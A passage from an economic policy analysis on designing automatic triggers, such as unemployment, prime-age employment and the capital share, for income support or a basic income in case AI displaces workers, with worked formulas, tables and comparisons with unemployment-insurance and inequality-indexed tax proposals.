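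These figures assume that everyone eligible claims benefits, but many don't. The two economists don't expect their reforms to do much for the economy as a whole. Their stronger argument is that the reforms would help people who have lost their jobs.

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber later compared automatic extensions of unemployment benefits with what Congress had actually done, and Congress did surprisingly well. Their University of Chicago working paper, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated the years from 2001 to 2015 under 18 automatic policies. Some gave people 26 or 52 extra weeks of benefits as soon as the national Sahm rule was triggered, and others waited for a state's unemployment rate to reach a given level. The simplest policy had a single threshold at 6.5 percent. The most generous began with 13 extra weeks at 5.5 percent and rose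 in steps to 52 weeks at 8.5 percent.

For each policy, they calculated how many people it would cover after their regular benefits ran out, and how weak the job market was when those people collected the money. Adding the Sahm rule always made the targeting worse. The rule can trigger extra benefits while unemployment is still low, so the average week of those benefits went to someone in a healthier job market. Congress's emergency extensions covered about as many people as the most generous policy without the Sahm rule, at a similar cost, and reached them when jobs were scarcer.

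This is good evidence against assuming that a formula will always outperform a legislature. But the targeting measure favors late action. A program that begins 18 months into a slump will score better than one that begins in the third month, even though people whose benefits ran out in between got nothing. The simulation also covers only two recessions, and Congress acted in both.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues warn that past behavior doesn't guarantee future performance. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021, while Congress argued about renewing them. In January 2014, the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. The best argument for automation in their results is therefore that people could count on the money and plan around it. Automation would also cost almost nothing beyond what Congress usually ends up spending. The official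 budget estimate would still show a cost, because the Congressional Budget Office compares a bill with existing law and does not assume that Congress will pass emergency programs.

Their results also favor a national trigger for the start of a recession. Six months after the national Sahm rule fired, a state's unemployment rate was at least a percentage point higher in about half the cases and lower in none. When they applied the rule to each state separately, unemployment often stayed flat or fell after it fired, partly because early estimates for a single state are unreliable.

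### What carries over to AI

Some of these lessons apply to almost any income trigger. If states have to share the cost, many will opt out. Requiring a program to stay on or off for a minimum period prevents abrupt changes when the indicator hovers near the threshold. Slightly wrong data do less damage when benefits change in several small steps rather than one large one.

The formulas carry over less well, because their designers expected unemployment to come back down. Suppose AI raised unemployment by a steady 0.03 percentage points a month. The Sahm indicator would settle at 0.36 and stay below its threshold, even as unemployment rose from 4 percent to 7.6 percent over ten years. A sudden, permanent jump would trigger both the Sahm rule and Extended Benefits, but the look-back would end Extended Benefits once the earlier periods used for comparison also had high unemployment.

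Sahm's later payments would handle a permanent jump in unemployment better, because they depend on how current unemployment compares with a fixed baseline, its level when the payments began. If unemployment went from 5 percent to 9 and stayed there, the full payment would arrive every year. This is the right response if the aim is to replace lost income, but Sahm expected the government to cover the cost with higher taxes in good years, which might not come if unemployment stayed high.

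AI could also hurt workers without many layoffs. In January 2026, Sahm was worried about very low hiring, which she did not think AI explained. *I just don't have a good feeling about this* (Pringle, 2026) reports that her indicator stood at 0.35 and that she warned recession tools might be wrong for a slower, structural change. By June the indicator had dropped to 0.07, which is reassuring about a recession but is little evidence of whether a new graduate can find a first job. Unemployment insurance wouldn't help that graduate either, and it generally excludes freelancers and the self-employed, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

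Even a well-timed trigger depends on the offices that send the money. The late payments and fraud of 2020 happened in a system of 53 separate programs, each with its own rules for who qualifies and how much they get. In The Hamilton Project's *A Plan to Reform the Unemployment Insurance System*, Arindrajit Dube partly blames "poor and underfunded administrative capacities" and proposes a single federal program. Congress has since held several hearings on fraud and overpayments, and in 2023 it took back some of the unspent money it had provided in 2021 for running unemployment insurance.

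Sending everyone the same amount is simpler because nobody has to check work histories, but the government still has to find people. In 2008, the IRS needed about 60 days to program its computers for a one-time stimulus payment. Of the 20 million Social Security and veterans' beneficiaries whom the Treasury tried to reach, 17 percent were eligible but never got the money. Most of them already received regular government payments, but the IRS required them to file a tax return to get the stimulus.

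## Choosing an economic indicator to trigger on

Existing programs use the unemployment rate as a trigger, and Anthropic would make it the main trigger for AI policy too, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month, soon after the month ends, and revises it very little. But the rate leaves out anyone who has not looked for work in the past four weeks. If people stop looking because they think AI has left no jobs for them, the unemployment rate falls even though they are still out of work.

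The harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues describe works largely this way. Over thirty years, AI raises the unemployment rate by only 2 percentage points but lowers labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, by 4 points. If unemployment started at 4 percent, it would end at about 6, so a law triggered at 10 percent, the level Anthropic associates with a recession-sized disruption, would never take effect.

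The participation rate would catch those people, but it also falls when the population ages or more young people stay in college. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) uses the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This prime-age employment rate has stayed around 80 percent for about thirty years, apart from clear drops in the financial crisis and the pandemic, so a lasting fall would stand out. It counts people without jobs the same way whether or not they are still looking for work. However, it leaves out most new graduates and doesn't respond to lower pay.

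### Pay, productivity and composite indexes

A trigger could instead follow wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. This might give the earliest warning, since Anthropic cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in those occupations. But average pay can rise because lower-paid workers lose their jobs. A law firm that lays off its junior staff and keeps its partners has a higher average salary. Something similar happened across the whole economy in 2020, when labor costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 8.5 percent in the second quarter and fell at a rate of 8.9 percent in the third. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) attributes the reversal to low-wage workers who lost their shifts during the lockdowns and then came back.

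A wage trigger also needs a list of occupations exposed to AI. The list would be out of date as soon as AI learned to do something new, and employers could avoid it by changing job titles.

Another possible sign is output that grows while hours worked do not. American business showed this pattern in the third quarter of 2026 and had come close a year earlier, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and hours at 0.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But quarterly productivity is a poor basis for a law. The bureau first estimated productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent and revised it to 4.9 percent about a month later, so a trigger set at 4 percent would have switched on without any change in the economy. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent, close to the average since 1947. Hours can also stop growing for a good reason,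 when people who earn more choose to work less.

Mills tries to cover several kinds of harm at once with a Job Disruption Index, which would trigger a tax on company shares. It adds up three terms:

Index = (100 − *E*) + (*U6* − *U3*) + 2 × (*P* − *W*) × *E*/100

*E* is the prime-age employment rate, so the first term is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 without a job. *U3* is the standard unemployment rate, and *U6* is a broader one that adds people who want a job but have recently stopped looking and people who can find only part-time work. *P* is the inflation rate and *W* is wage growth. Mills puts the healthy level of the index at 22 and estimates that it peaked at 35 after the financial crisis. The tax would start once the index had stayed above 37 for six months.

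The wage term has a serious flaw because it measures how fast pay is falling, not how far it has fallen. If employment stayed at its normal level but wages lagged prices by 3 percentage points a year for ten years, the index would be only 20 + 3 + 4.8 = 27.8 throughout, although pay would have lost about a quarter of its buying power. A sudden 10 percent cut in real pay would push the index to 39 and start the tax. A year later, the cut would drop out of the calculation and the index would return to 23, below the 33 at which Mills suggests switching the tax off, even though pay would still be 10 percent lower. Comparing real wages with a fixed starting year would avoid both problems, but the index would still respond to a jump in oil prices, which lowers real wages regardless of AI.

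### How the accounts produce the capital share

None of these measures shows who receives the income from AI. The capital share does, but statisticians don't observe it directly. They add up what employers pay, and whatever is left of national income has to be divided among several categories, some of which belong to neither workers nor investors. The example below uses invented round numbers of about the right size for the United States. Out of every $100 of gross domestic income:

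- employees receive $50 in pay and benefits
- self-employed people and partners earn $7
- corporations make $14 in profit
- landlords and homeowners receive $4 in rent
- lenders receive $2 in interest and similar payments
- governments collect $7 in sales taxes, tariffs and other taxes on production
- $16 covers depreciation, the wearing out of buildings, machines and software

| What counts as capital income | Calculation | Capital share |
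|---|---|---|
| Everything except employees' pay | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| The same, but with $5 of self-employed income counted as pay | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| The same, without depreciation | 29 / 84 | 35% |
| The same, without production taxes | 22 / 77 | 29% |
| The same, without housing | 18 / 73 | 25% |

Each definition is reasonable for some purpose, and the capital share of this one economy is anywhere from 25 to 50 percent.

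Self-employment makes the capital share hard to measure because the accounts record only the total earnings of the self-employed. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, asks whether such income is wages or profit. The official measure for American business credits the self-employed with a wage for their hours, based on what employees earn. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, suggests that part of the measured fall in labor's share may come from professionals who do the same work as before but now receive their earnings as business profits. Tax law influences that choice, so a tax reform unrelated to technology could change the measured capital share and affect a trigger based on it.

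Whether to subtract depreciation matters more for AI than for most technologies. Computer chips lose their value within a few years, so companies that fill data centers with them must set aside a lot of income to replace them. That money raises the gross capital share, but nobody can spend it on anything else. A net measure leaves it out, but statisticians have to estimate depreciation, and nobody knows yet how long the latest chips will stay useful.

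Sherk (2016), in *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that depreciation and the treatment of self-employment together explain the whole apparent fall in labor's share up to then. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* found that gross and net labor shares had generally fallen together in most countries over four decades. The Tax Foundation, which also favors net income, puts the American capital share at no more than 31.7 percent, even if all self-employment income counts as capital income. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks investors take half of what Americans earn, but it doesn't settle whether investors' share is growing.

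The capital share includes housing because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. A retired couple in a paid-off house are counted as receiving capital income, even though they get no money. Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term rise in capital's net share in large developed countries came entirely from housing, and that outside housing the recent rise had only reversed an earlier fall. A housing shortage could therefore trigger a basic income tied to the whole-economy figure. The official measure for nonfarm business is a better choice because it leaves out owner-occupied homes.

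Companies pay some of their staff in stock. National accounts generally count this as pay when the employee exercises an option or receives the shares, so a booming stock market can raise the labor share. If the employee keeps the shares and they double in value, the gain counts toward neither the labor share nor the capital share, because national income excludes capital gains. This is an important limit on any capital share trigger, because the founders and investors of an AI company could become hundreds of billions of dollars richer, years before it made a profit, without moving the indicator.

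*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) raises a different objection, that shareholders have not gained at workers' expense. From early 2015 to early 2026, American wages and salaries rose 68 percent and after-tax corporate profits rose 113 percent, but dividends and interest payments together rose only 52 percent. Companies kept most of the additional profit to reinvest. But retained profits still belong to the shareholders and normally make their shares more valuable, so a measure of capital income should include them. Long's stronger point is that taxes on production, including tariffs, rose 87 percent in the same period. That income went to the government, and a formula that treats everything except wages as capital income would count a tariff increase as a gain for investors.

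The best measure for a basic income trigger is probably capital's share of net business-sector income, excluding production taxes and housing, with a fixed rule for dividing self-employed earnings between labor and capital. This measure would be less familiar than the headline figures, so the statute would have to define it.

### Whether the line was crossed before modern AI

The official labor share for nonfarm business stayed close to 63 percent for most of the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by New York Fed economists on the blog Liberty Street Economics. Capital's share rose from about 34 percent at the end of 1960 to 47.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

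Suppose Congress had taken 37 percent as the normal capital share and set a trigger 2 or 3 points higher, at 39 or 40 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016), the labor share began to fall in 2001 and was about 56 percent by 2014. Capital's share was then about 44 percent, well above both thresholds, eight years before the release of ChatGPT. A basic income with either threshold would have been paying out for well over a decade by now. That is a false alarm if the payment is meant to respond to AI, but not if it is meant to share capital income regardless of why it grew.

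A sloping trend gives the opposite result. Popular Information puts the labor share at 63.9 percent in early 2000. From then until 2014, capital's share rose by a little over half a point a year. At that rate, it would now be about 51 percent. The actual figure is nearly 4 points lower, so a trigger set above this trend would not fire today, even after the largest shift toward capital on record.

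Congress could also measure the change from the labor share's level just before the pandemic. Liberty Street Economics found that the share had since fallen 1.6 points below that level, and the share dropped about another point during 2026. The decline so far would probably set off a 2-point trigger but not a 3-point one. A law that says "above trend" without giving the starting year and the slope leaves the most important decision to whoever does the calculation.

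Revisions to the data can also switch a trigger on or off. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a labor share of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest on record. In May, the Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and also called it the lowest on record, which could be true only if the government had since revised the older figure upward. By August, the official figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 53.7 percent, according to GDN Online. A trigger set at a capital share of 46 percent would have been on in January, off in May and on again in August.

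The capital share also tends to fall early in a recession, because profits usually drop faster than pay at first. Labor's share rises while people are losing their jobs, then falls again during the recovery. The New York Fed economists found this pattern in most recessions before 2000 and again in the pandemic. A basic income tied only to the capital share could therefore shrink when the most people needed it.

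### Nordhaus's test for an economic singularity

A rising capital share could also serve as a sign that AI is about to transform the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) uses "singularity" for a point after which progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all labor. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper and firms buy only 5 percent more of it, they spend less on it and its share of their costs falls. If they buy 15 percent more, they spend more on it and its share rises. If computing's share keeps rising this way, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent and labor no longer limits how fast the economy can grow.

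Nordhaus calls the capital share a "central diagnostic" for an approaching singularity. It is more practical than productivity because it compares two sums of money, so statisticians don't have to estimate how much better this year's computers are. In Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. The actual share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Only two of seven tests pointed toward a singularity: the capital share and the growing weight of information technology in the capital stock. Nordhaus also warned that nobody understood well why capital's share was rising, and that mismeasurement or housing might explain much of it.

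At the same pace, today's 47.3 percent would still take about 70 years to reach 80, so the projected date has hardly moved. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates twelve related indicators every month. It classes the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets as "strong evidence" of a takeoff in growth. Three other indicators give mild evidence, and seven, including output and productivity growth, are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

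The capital share is rated strong, but a steady continuation of its old trend is enough to earn that top rating, because the lab compares recent figures with a forecast that holds the share at its 2010 level. The lab chose this method because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence, but it is the wrong comparison for judging whether AI has changed anything since 2022.

Nordhaus's test is also a poor guide to who needs money. In the basic model, wages rise very fast as labor's share shrinks toward zero, because each worker has far more capital to work with. Workers would receive a tiny part of an enormous income and be much richer than today. But if computers can fully replace unskilled workers and not skilled ones, unskilled wages fall along with the price of computers. If income support sets a floor under wages, nearly all unskilled workers lose their jobs instead. The capital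 share rises in both versions of the model, so a policy designer who cares about poverty also needs a measure of employment or wages.

### The candidates compared

| Indicator | What it detects | Delay and revisions | False alarms | Misses | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Income moving from workers to owners | Quarterly, after about five weeks; revisions can cross a threshold | Housing shortages, tariffs, recoveries from recessions | Job losses early in a recession; inequality among workers; stock gains | Moderate: owners can take pay as profit or book profits abroad |
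| Unemployment | People looking for work | Monthly; small revisions | More people entering the job market | People who stop looking; lower pay | Low |
| Participation or employment, ages 25 to 54 | People who have given up looking (employment also counts job seekers) | Monthly; small revisions | Pandemics; more people studying or raising children | New graduates; lower pay | Low |
| Wages in exposed occupations | Falling pay where AI is most useful | Depends on the survey; small samples are noisy | A slump in one industry | Layoffs of junior staff; occupations not on the list | High: employers can change job titles |
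| Productivity growth without job growth | Output that needs no extra work | Quarterly; large revisions | Reopening after a lockdown; people choosing shorter hours | Job losses while output is weak | Low |
| Composite index | Several kinds of harm together | As slow as its slowest part | Oil prices | Slow declines in pay | Low for companies, but a small change in the weights can decide the result |

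No single row is good enough for a large, permanent payment. Prime-age employment is the best choice for detecting lost work, and it is hard to game. The capital share is better for deciding how much income there is to distribute. A law could start payments when either one crossed its threshold, which would reduce misses at the price of more false alarms, or require both, which would do the reverse. Neither would respond if AI enriched only the richest fifth of people without costing any jobs, and for that the law would need a direct measure of inequality. (The risk that a government tampers with its own statistics applies to every row.)

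### Readings in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Employers were hardly hiring, but an unemployment trigger set at any of the usual levels would not have activated.

The income figures are more striking. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits made up less than half of American income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter. Over the same period, hourly pay in nonfarm business rose 0.7 percent after inflation, and hours worked rose 0.2 percent.

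A basic income that starts when capital's share of income reaches 50 percent would already be paid under one definition of that share but not under others. The share is 50.4 percent of gross domestic income if it includes everything except employees' pay. It is 47.3 percent on the official business measure and less than a third on the Tax Foundation's net measure. Under the net measure, payments would be decades away even if the share rose steadily.

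### Must the law show that AI was the cause?

Experts looking at nearly the same figures disagree about how much AI contributed to them. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributed the rise in productivity and the fall in labor's share at least partly to companies adopting AI. In September, Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the productivity gains predate AI. Daco points to a decade of earlier automation, heavy investment, and companies that stopped hiring after taking on too many people following the pandemic. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalization as reasons for the longer-term decline in labor's share. An April 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics says the forces behind low interest rates also affect the labor share.

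New York Fed economists found that the decline in labor's share since the pandemic looks much like earlier ones. It happened within industries, not because business moved to industries that employ fewer people. This is evidence against a sudden break, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since an insurer that automates its claims department also lowers labor's share within its industry.

The case for ignoring cause is that people who lose their income need help whatever the reason. An official can check in a minute whether a published figure has passed 50 percent, whereas a study of what caused the change could take years and still leave experts divided. Many losses are also indirect. If an accounting firm replaces half its staff with AI and the café downstairs closes as a result, the waiters have lost their jobs because of AI, but the café's owner would truthfully blame a lack of customers.

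Opponents can reply that the right remedy depends on the cause. If homeowners' rents are pushing up the capital share, a country should build more homes, and if a few companies can overcharge their customers, it should enforce its competition laws. A monthly check would fix neither problem and might reduce the pressure to fix them. This is a good reason to choose a narrow indicator, such as one that excludes housing, but a weak reason to require proof of the cause before paying people, because the government can pay them while it looks for the cause.

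The case for requiring proof that AI caused the decline is strongest when AI companies have to pay for the program. They can fairly object to a special tax for a decline that began in 2001, when most of them didn't exist. Voters who agreed to insure people against AI might also feel cheated if an ordinary recession triggered payments. Without a test of cause, the program could become a permanent benefit that no legislature knowingly approved.

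But a legal test of cause would give those companies a way to avoid paying. They have the best data on how their customers use AI, and they would have an incentive to argue that something else caused the harm. Anthropic says that official statistics don't yet track AI's effects fast enough and that data from a single company can't show the full effect. A court or agency that required firm proof would therefore tend not to find it until well after the harm was done.

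The law can reasonably treat the payment and the tax differently. Income support should depend only on the capital share, whatever causes it to rise. The threshold should be above the level on the day the law passes, so that the decline in labor's share since 2001 doesn't trigger payments by itself. A special tax on AI companies needs a closer connection to AI, which taxing their revenue or profits can provide. That tax raises more when AI makes more money, and nobody has to prove who lost a job because of AI.

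## Writing a basic income formula tied to the capital share

Once a legislature has chosen the capital share as its indicator, it needs a rule that turns a percentage into money. A simple one is

Total payment as a share of GDP = *k* × max(0, *s* − *s*\*)

Here *s* is the capital share, *s*\* is the threshold, and *k* is the fraction of the extra capital income that goes to the public. The "max" sets the payment to zero when the share is below the threshold, so nobody owes money under the formula.

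Suppose that GDP is $32 trillion, the country has 270 million adults, the threshold is 42 percent and capital's share is 50 percent, which is 8 points over. If *k* is 1, the total payment is 8 percent of GDP, or $2.56 trillion, and each adult gets about $9,500 a year. If *k* is 0.4, the total is 3.2 percent of GDP and each adult gets about $3,800. (The round numbers are only for illustration. Capital's share on the official American business measure is already 47.3 percent, so a threshold of 42 would start the payments at once.)

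The payment also grows with GDP. If AI doubled the size of the economy and capital's share stayed at 50 percent, everyone would get twice as much. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a fixed dollar amount would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy.

The share and the income it multiplies have to cover the same part of the economy. If the statute measures *s* in the business sector alone, it should multiply *s* by business income, not by GDP, or the payments it requires will exceed the extra capital income.

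### How much of the gain to take

In the example, owners of capital receive $16 trillion. If their share were still 42 percent, they would receive $13.44 trillion. The difference of $2.56 trillion is what the government pays out when *k* is 1. Owners as a group keep 42 percent of GDP however far capital's share rises, so they gain only if the whole economy grows.

If a new round of automation then raises GDP by 1 percent and capital's share by 2 points, owners' income rises by about $806 billion. They keep $134 billion of that, or a sixth, if *k* is 1, and two-thirds if *k* is 0.4.

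This would affect a single company less than owners as a group. If the money came from a uniform tax on capital income, the rate in the example would be 16 percent, and a company that automated would barely change the national share or the rate. But investors would know that the rate had to rise with the share, to 30 percent if capital received 60 percent of GDP and to 47.5 percent if it received 80 percent, all on top of existing taxes. If part of the rise in *s* only covered the cost of replacing worn-out computer chips, the tax would take more than the owners had gained when *k* was 1.

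The economist Awal modeled a basic income of $10,000 per adult, close to the larger payment in the example, financed by a proportional increase in income tax. The richest fifth's share of income fell from 65 to 52 percent. But people saved and invested less, output shrank, and the overall loss of welfare was equivalent to a 6.2 percent cut in everyone's consumption. The model describes today's economy, without a surge of AI profits to tax. It therefore probably overstates the damage in a world where the trigger had fired, but the result is still a reason to be wary of a *k* near 1.

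### Cliffs, ramps and revised figures

Suppose a law instead pays every adult $3,800 once capital's share reaches 50 percent, and nothing below that. The first estimate for the year is 50.2 percent, and statisticians later revise it to 49.2. Under this cliff, the one-point revision determines whether the government owes the public a trillion dollars. Under the ramp with *k* at 0.4, the same revision lowers the payment from about $3,890 to $3,410, a drop of $40 a month. With *k* at 1, the drop would be about $100 a month, so a larger *k* also makes the payment more sensitive to errors in the data.

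A cliff works better than a ramp when the capital share is far from the threshold, because revising the share from 55 to 54 percent leaves payments unchanged, while a ramp adjusts them with every revision. But those adjustments are small enough for the government to add to or subtract from later payments without asking anyone for money back. A ramp also makes it much less important to choose exactly the right threshold, because payments start small. With *k* at 0.4, each adult gets about $20 a month when the capital share is half a point above the threshold.

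### Averages, limits, floors and caps

Profits also swing with the business cycle, which adds to the noise from revisions. A law could use the average capital share over three years, so that a one-point error in a single year would change the payment by about $160 instead of $470. It could also limit how much the payment changes from one year to the next.

In the table, capital's share jumps from 42 to 50 percent, stays there for four years and then falls back to 42. The figures are in dollars per adult and assume that *k* is 0.4 and GDP is constant.

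| Year | Capital share | Plain ramp | Three-year average | Average, with changes limited to $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3,790 | 1,260 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 3,790 | 2,530 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 3,790 | 3,790 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 3,790 | 3,790 | 3,790 |
| 5 | 42% | 0 | 2,530 | 2,790 |
| 6 | 42% | 0 | 1,260 | 1,790 |
| 7 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 790 |
| 8 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each version pays about $15,170 per adult over the eight years, but the timing is very different. Averaging delivers a third of the full amount in the first year, when people have had the least time to adjust, and adding the limit reduces that to about a quarter. In return, nobody loses $3,790 overnight in year 5. (The government also has to keep paying after the extra capital income has gone, so it must have saved some of it.)

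Limiting only the cuts would be better. With a plain ramp on the way up and a $1,000 limit on the way down, people would get the full payment immediately and have three years to adapt to losing it. That would cost about $5,400 more per adult over the episode.

Separate thresholds for starting and stopping payments prevent a program from switching on and off repeatedly. For example, payments could start when the average share reached 44 percent and stop only when it fell below 42. A cliff badly needs this protection, but a ramp doesn't because so little money is at stake near its threshold. With a ramp, waiting until 44 percent would also delay the program and create a small cliff, with a first payment of about $950. The main benefit would be administrative, because the program would avoid sending 270 million people payments as small as $20 a year.

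A floor guarantees a minimum payment whatever the capital share is. A floor of $50 a month would cost $162 billion a year. It would keep the payment system in working order and give people something to count on in a recession, when the formula might pay less. But the government would have to fund it even when there was no extra capital income.

A cap on total payments would limit the program's cost. If the law set the cap at 6 percent of GDP, the payment would stop growing once capital's share reached 57 percent. At a share of 80 percent, each adult would get about $7,100 instead of $18,000, so the cap would do the most harm in the extreme case that best justifies the law. A legislature could instead require a vote before spending exceeded 6 percent of GDP, though this would make future payments less certain.

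### Does the money reach people who need it?

Capital's share can rise without hurting workers. In the economic model in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, automation always lowers labor's share, but wages can rise or fall. If capital's share reached 50 percent while everyone had a job and earned more than before, the formula would still pay each person $3,800. Those payments are fine if the purpose is to share the gains from automation, but wasteful if it is to prevent hardship.

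The opposite failure, in which many people lose their jobs and the payment barely rises, is worse. Suppose 5 million people lose jobs that paid $60,000 a year, and all of those wages, $300 billion in total, turn into profit. That is a little under 1 percent of GDP, so capital's share goes from 50 to 50.9 percent, and with *k* at 0.4 the annual payment rises by about $440. Someone who lost a $60,000 salary gets the same increase as everyone who kept their job. If the employers pass some of the savings on to their customers, or spend them on higher salaries for a few engineers, the capital share rises by even less.

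The same public money, divided among only the 5 million, would give each $24,000. One way to target the money is wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, such aid also reduces excessive automation, which a basic income does not.

Universal payments become more attractive as the losses spread, because there are fewer people to exclude. But even if 100 million people lost $60,000 jobs, the formula would add only about $8,900 per adult unless GDP also grew. A payment tied to the capital share can supplement unemployment insurance but is a poor replacement for it.

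### Taxes indexed to inequality

A formula could follow the distribution of income directly. Burman, Shiller and colleagues (2006), in *The Rising Tide Tax System*, proposed that income tax rates adjust automatically so that each part of the population keeps the share of after-tax income it had in a chosen year. Taxes would become more progressive when inequality grows and less progressive when it shrinks. The economists think of this as insurance. Nobody knows which groups future changes will favor, so people in every group could benefit from agreeing beforehand to share the gains and losses.

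They calculated which tax rates would have given the United States of 2002 the income distribution of 1979. Between those years, the top 1 percent's share of after-tax income rose from 7.5 to 11.4 percent. Full indexation, the equivalent of setting *k* to 1, would have raised the top tax rate from 34.7 to 77 percent and given a single person a flat credit of $2,452 a year, in effect a small basic income. Undoing a quarter of the change would have required a top rate of 48.7 percent and a credit of $617.

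These calculations assume that people report the same income whatever the tax rate. When Burman and colleagues let reported income fall as rates rose, full indexation no longer worked. Even the best set of rates they found left the top 1 percent with a share over a third higher than in 1979. They concluded that partial indexation is better. Their simulation covers all income, not just capital income, but it is useful evidence for keeping *k* well below 1.

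They also faced some of the timing problems a capital-share formula would have. Tax statistics took about two years to appear. A moving average would have reduced the effect of unusual years but weakened the insurance. In a recession that hurt the rich most, a symmetrical rule would have cut taxes for the rich and raised them for poor families. They suggested the government borrow during recessions so that indexation wouldn't increase anyone's taxes.

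In the *New York Times*, the law professors Ayres and Edlin (2011) proposed a blunter rule, an automatic extra tax that would limit the average after-tax income of the top 1 percent to 36 times the median household income. Each year the Internal Revenue Service would calculate the previous year's ratio. If it was above 36, the agency would set a new tax rate on income above roughly $330,000, high enough to bring the ratio back down, according to ABA Journal's *Law Profs*. In the formula, *k* would again be 1.

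Ayres and Edlin think top earners would have an extra reason to help ordinary people prosper, because the limit rises with the median. The incentive is probably weak, since hardly any individual or company can move the national median, and anyone who tried would bear the cost alone while the whole top 1 percent got the lower tax.

The choice of 36 is also open to question. It was the actual ratio in 2006, the latest year for which they had data, but in 1980 the ratio was only 12.5. *A tax on inequality*, a reply, asked why anyone who thought the rich already had too much would want to freeze inequality where it was. The same question applies to *s*\*. A threshold at today's capital share leaves in place the changes since 2001, while a lower one starts redistributing income immediately. A legislature may well want that, but it should then vote openly for a tax and a payment that start now,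 rather than present them as insurance against AI.

### Giving people capital instead

Universal basic capital would not require a legislature to choose a threshold, because its dividends rise automatically with profits. Growiec and colleagues compare ways to redistribute income in an economy where AI can do all essential work. In their model, capital's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent, and inequality then depends entirely on who owns the capital or receives the income from it. Universal basic capital would reduce inequality, as would a basic income that was funded by capital taxes and grew with capital income. In principle, both could leave people with the same after-tax income, but under the basic income a small group would still own the capital. The economists expect those owners to try to move their capital abroad or hide its value, and to lobby for the payment to grow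 more slowly than their profits.

In terms of the formula, a fixed claim on capital income is a ramp with a threshold of zero. In the example, a claim on 6.4 percent of all capital income would pay each adult the same $3,790 as the ramp with *k* at 0.4. But the two payments behave differently at any other capital share, even if GDP stays the same:

| Capital share | Ramp above 42 percent | Claim on 6.4 percent of capital income |
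|---|---|---|
| 42% | $0 | $3,190 |
| 50% | $3,790 | $3,790 |
| 60% | $8,530 | $4,550 |
| 80% | $18,010 | $6,070 |

The fixed claim needs no trigger because it already pays people before any disruption. But the country pays even if no disruption ever comes, and if one does, the payments respond only mildly.

It also needs more than $20 trillion at the start. At an annual return of 5 percent, an income of $3,790 requires about $76,000 in assets for each of 270 million adults. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, cite Norway and Alaska, which had oil, and Australia, where employers and employees have built up $4.2 trillion in retirement savings. Most governments don't have oil, and contributions from wages stop if the jobs disappear. Voluntary saving won't raise enough either, since half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, according to a survey they cite.

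One proposal is to tax technology companies' revenue from personal data. A study for California estimated that a 1 percent tax would raise $434 million a year on 2021 figures, or about $11 per resident. Advisers to the new federal investment accounts for children have discussed lending each child $1,000, to be repaid without interest after 18 years. At a 5 percent return, the child would keep about $1,400. The loans are a sensible way to start a savings habit, but neither sum is close to a basic income.

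Berggruen and Gardels call basic income a redistributive handout and say that universal basic capital avoids this by spreading wealth from the outset. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because the shares have to come from somebody. If the government buys them on the market, the price already reflects the AI profits investors expect, so the public does especially well only if profits exceed those expectations. To capture gains that investors already foresee, the government would have to get shares below the market price, for instance by requiring companies to hand some over, which is effectively a tax.

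Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, or the capital would end up concentrated again. But a family facing eviction would then own tens of thousands of dollars in shares that it couldn't sell. Trammell and Ho ask why the government shouldn't just give people cash, which they could use to buy shares. They offer several possible answers, including that many people would save too little and that a few very rich owners might gain dangerous political power. A large public fund can also buy into private companies that small investors can't.

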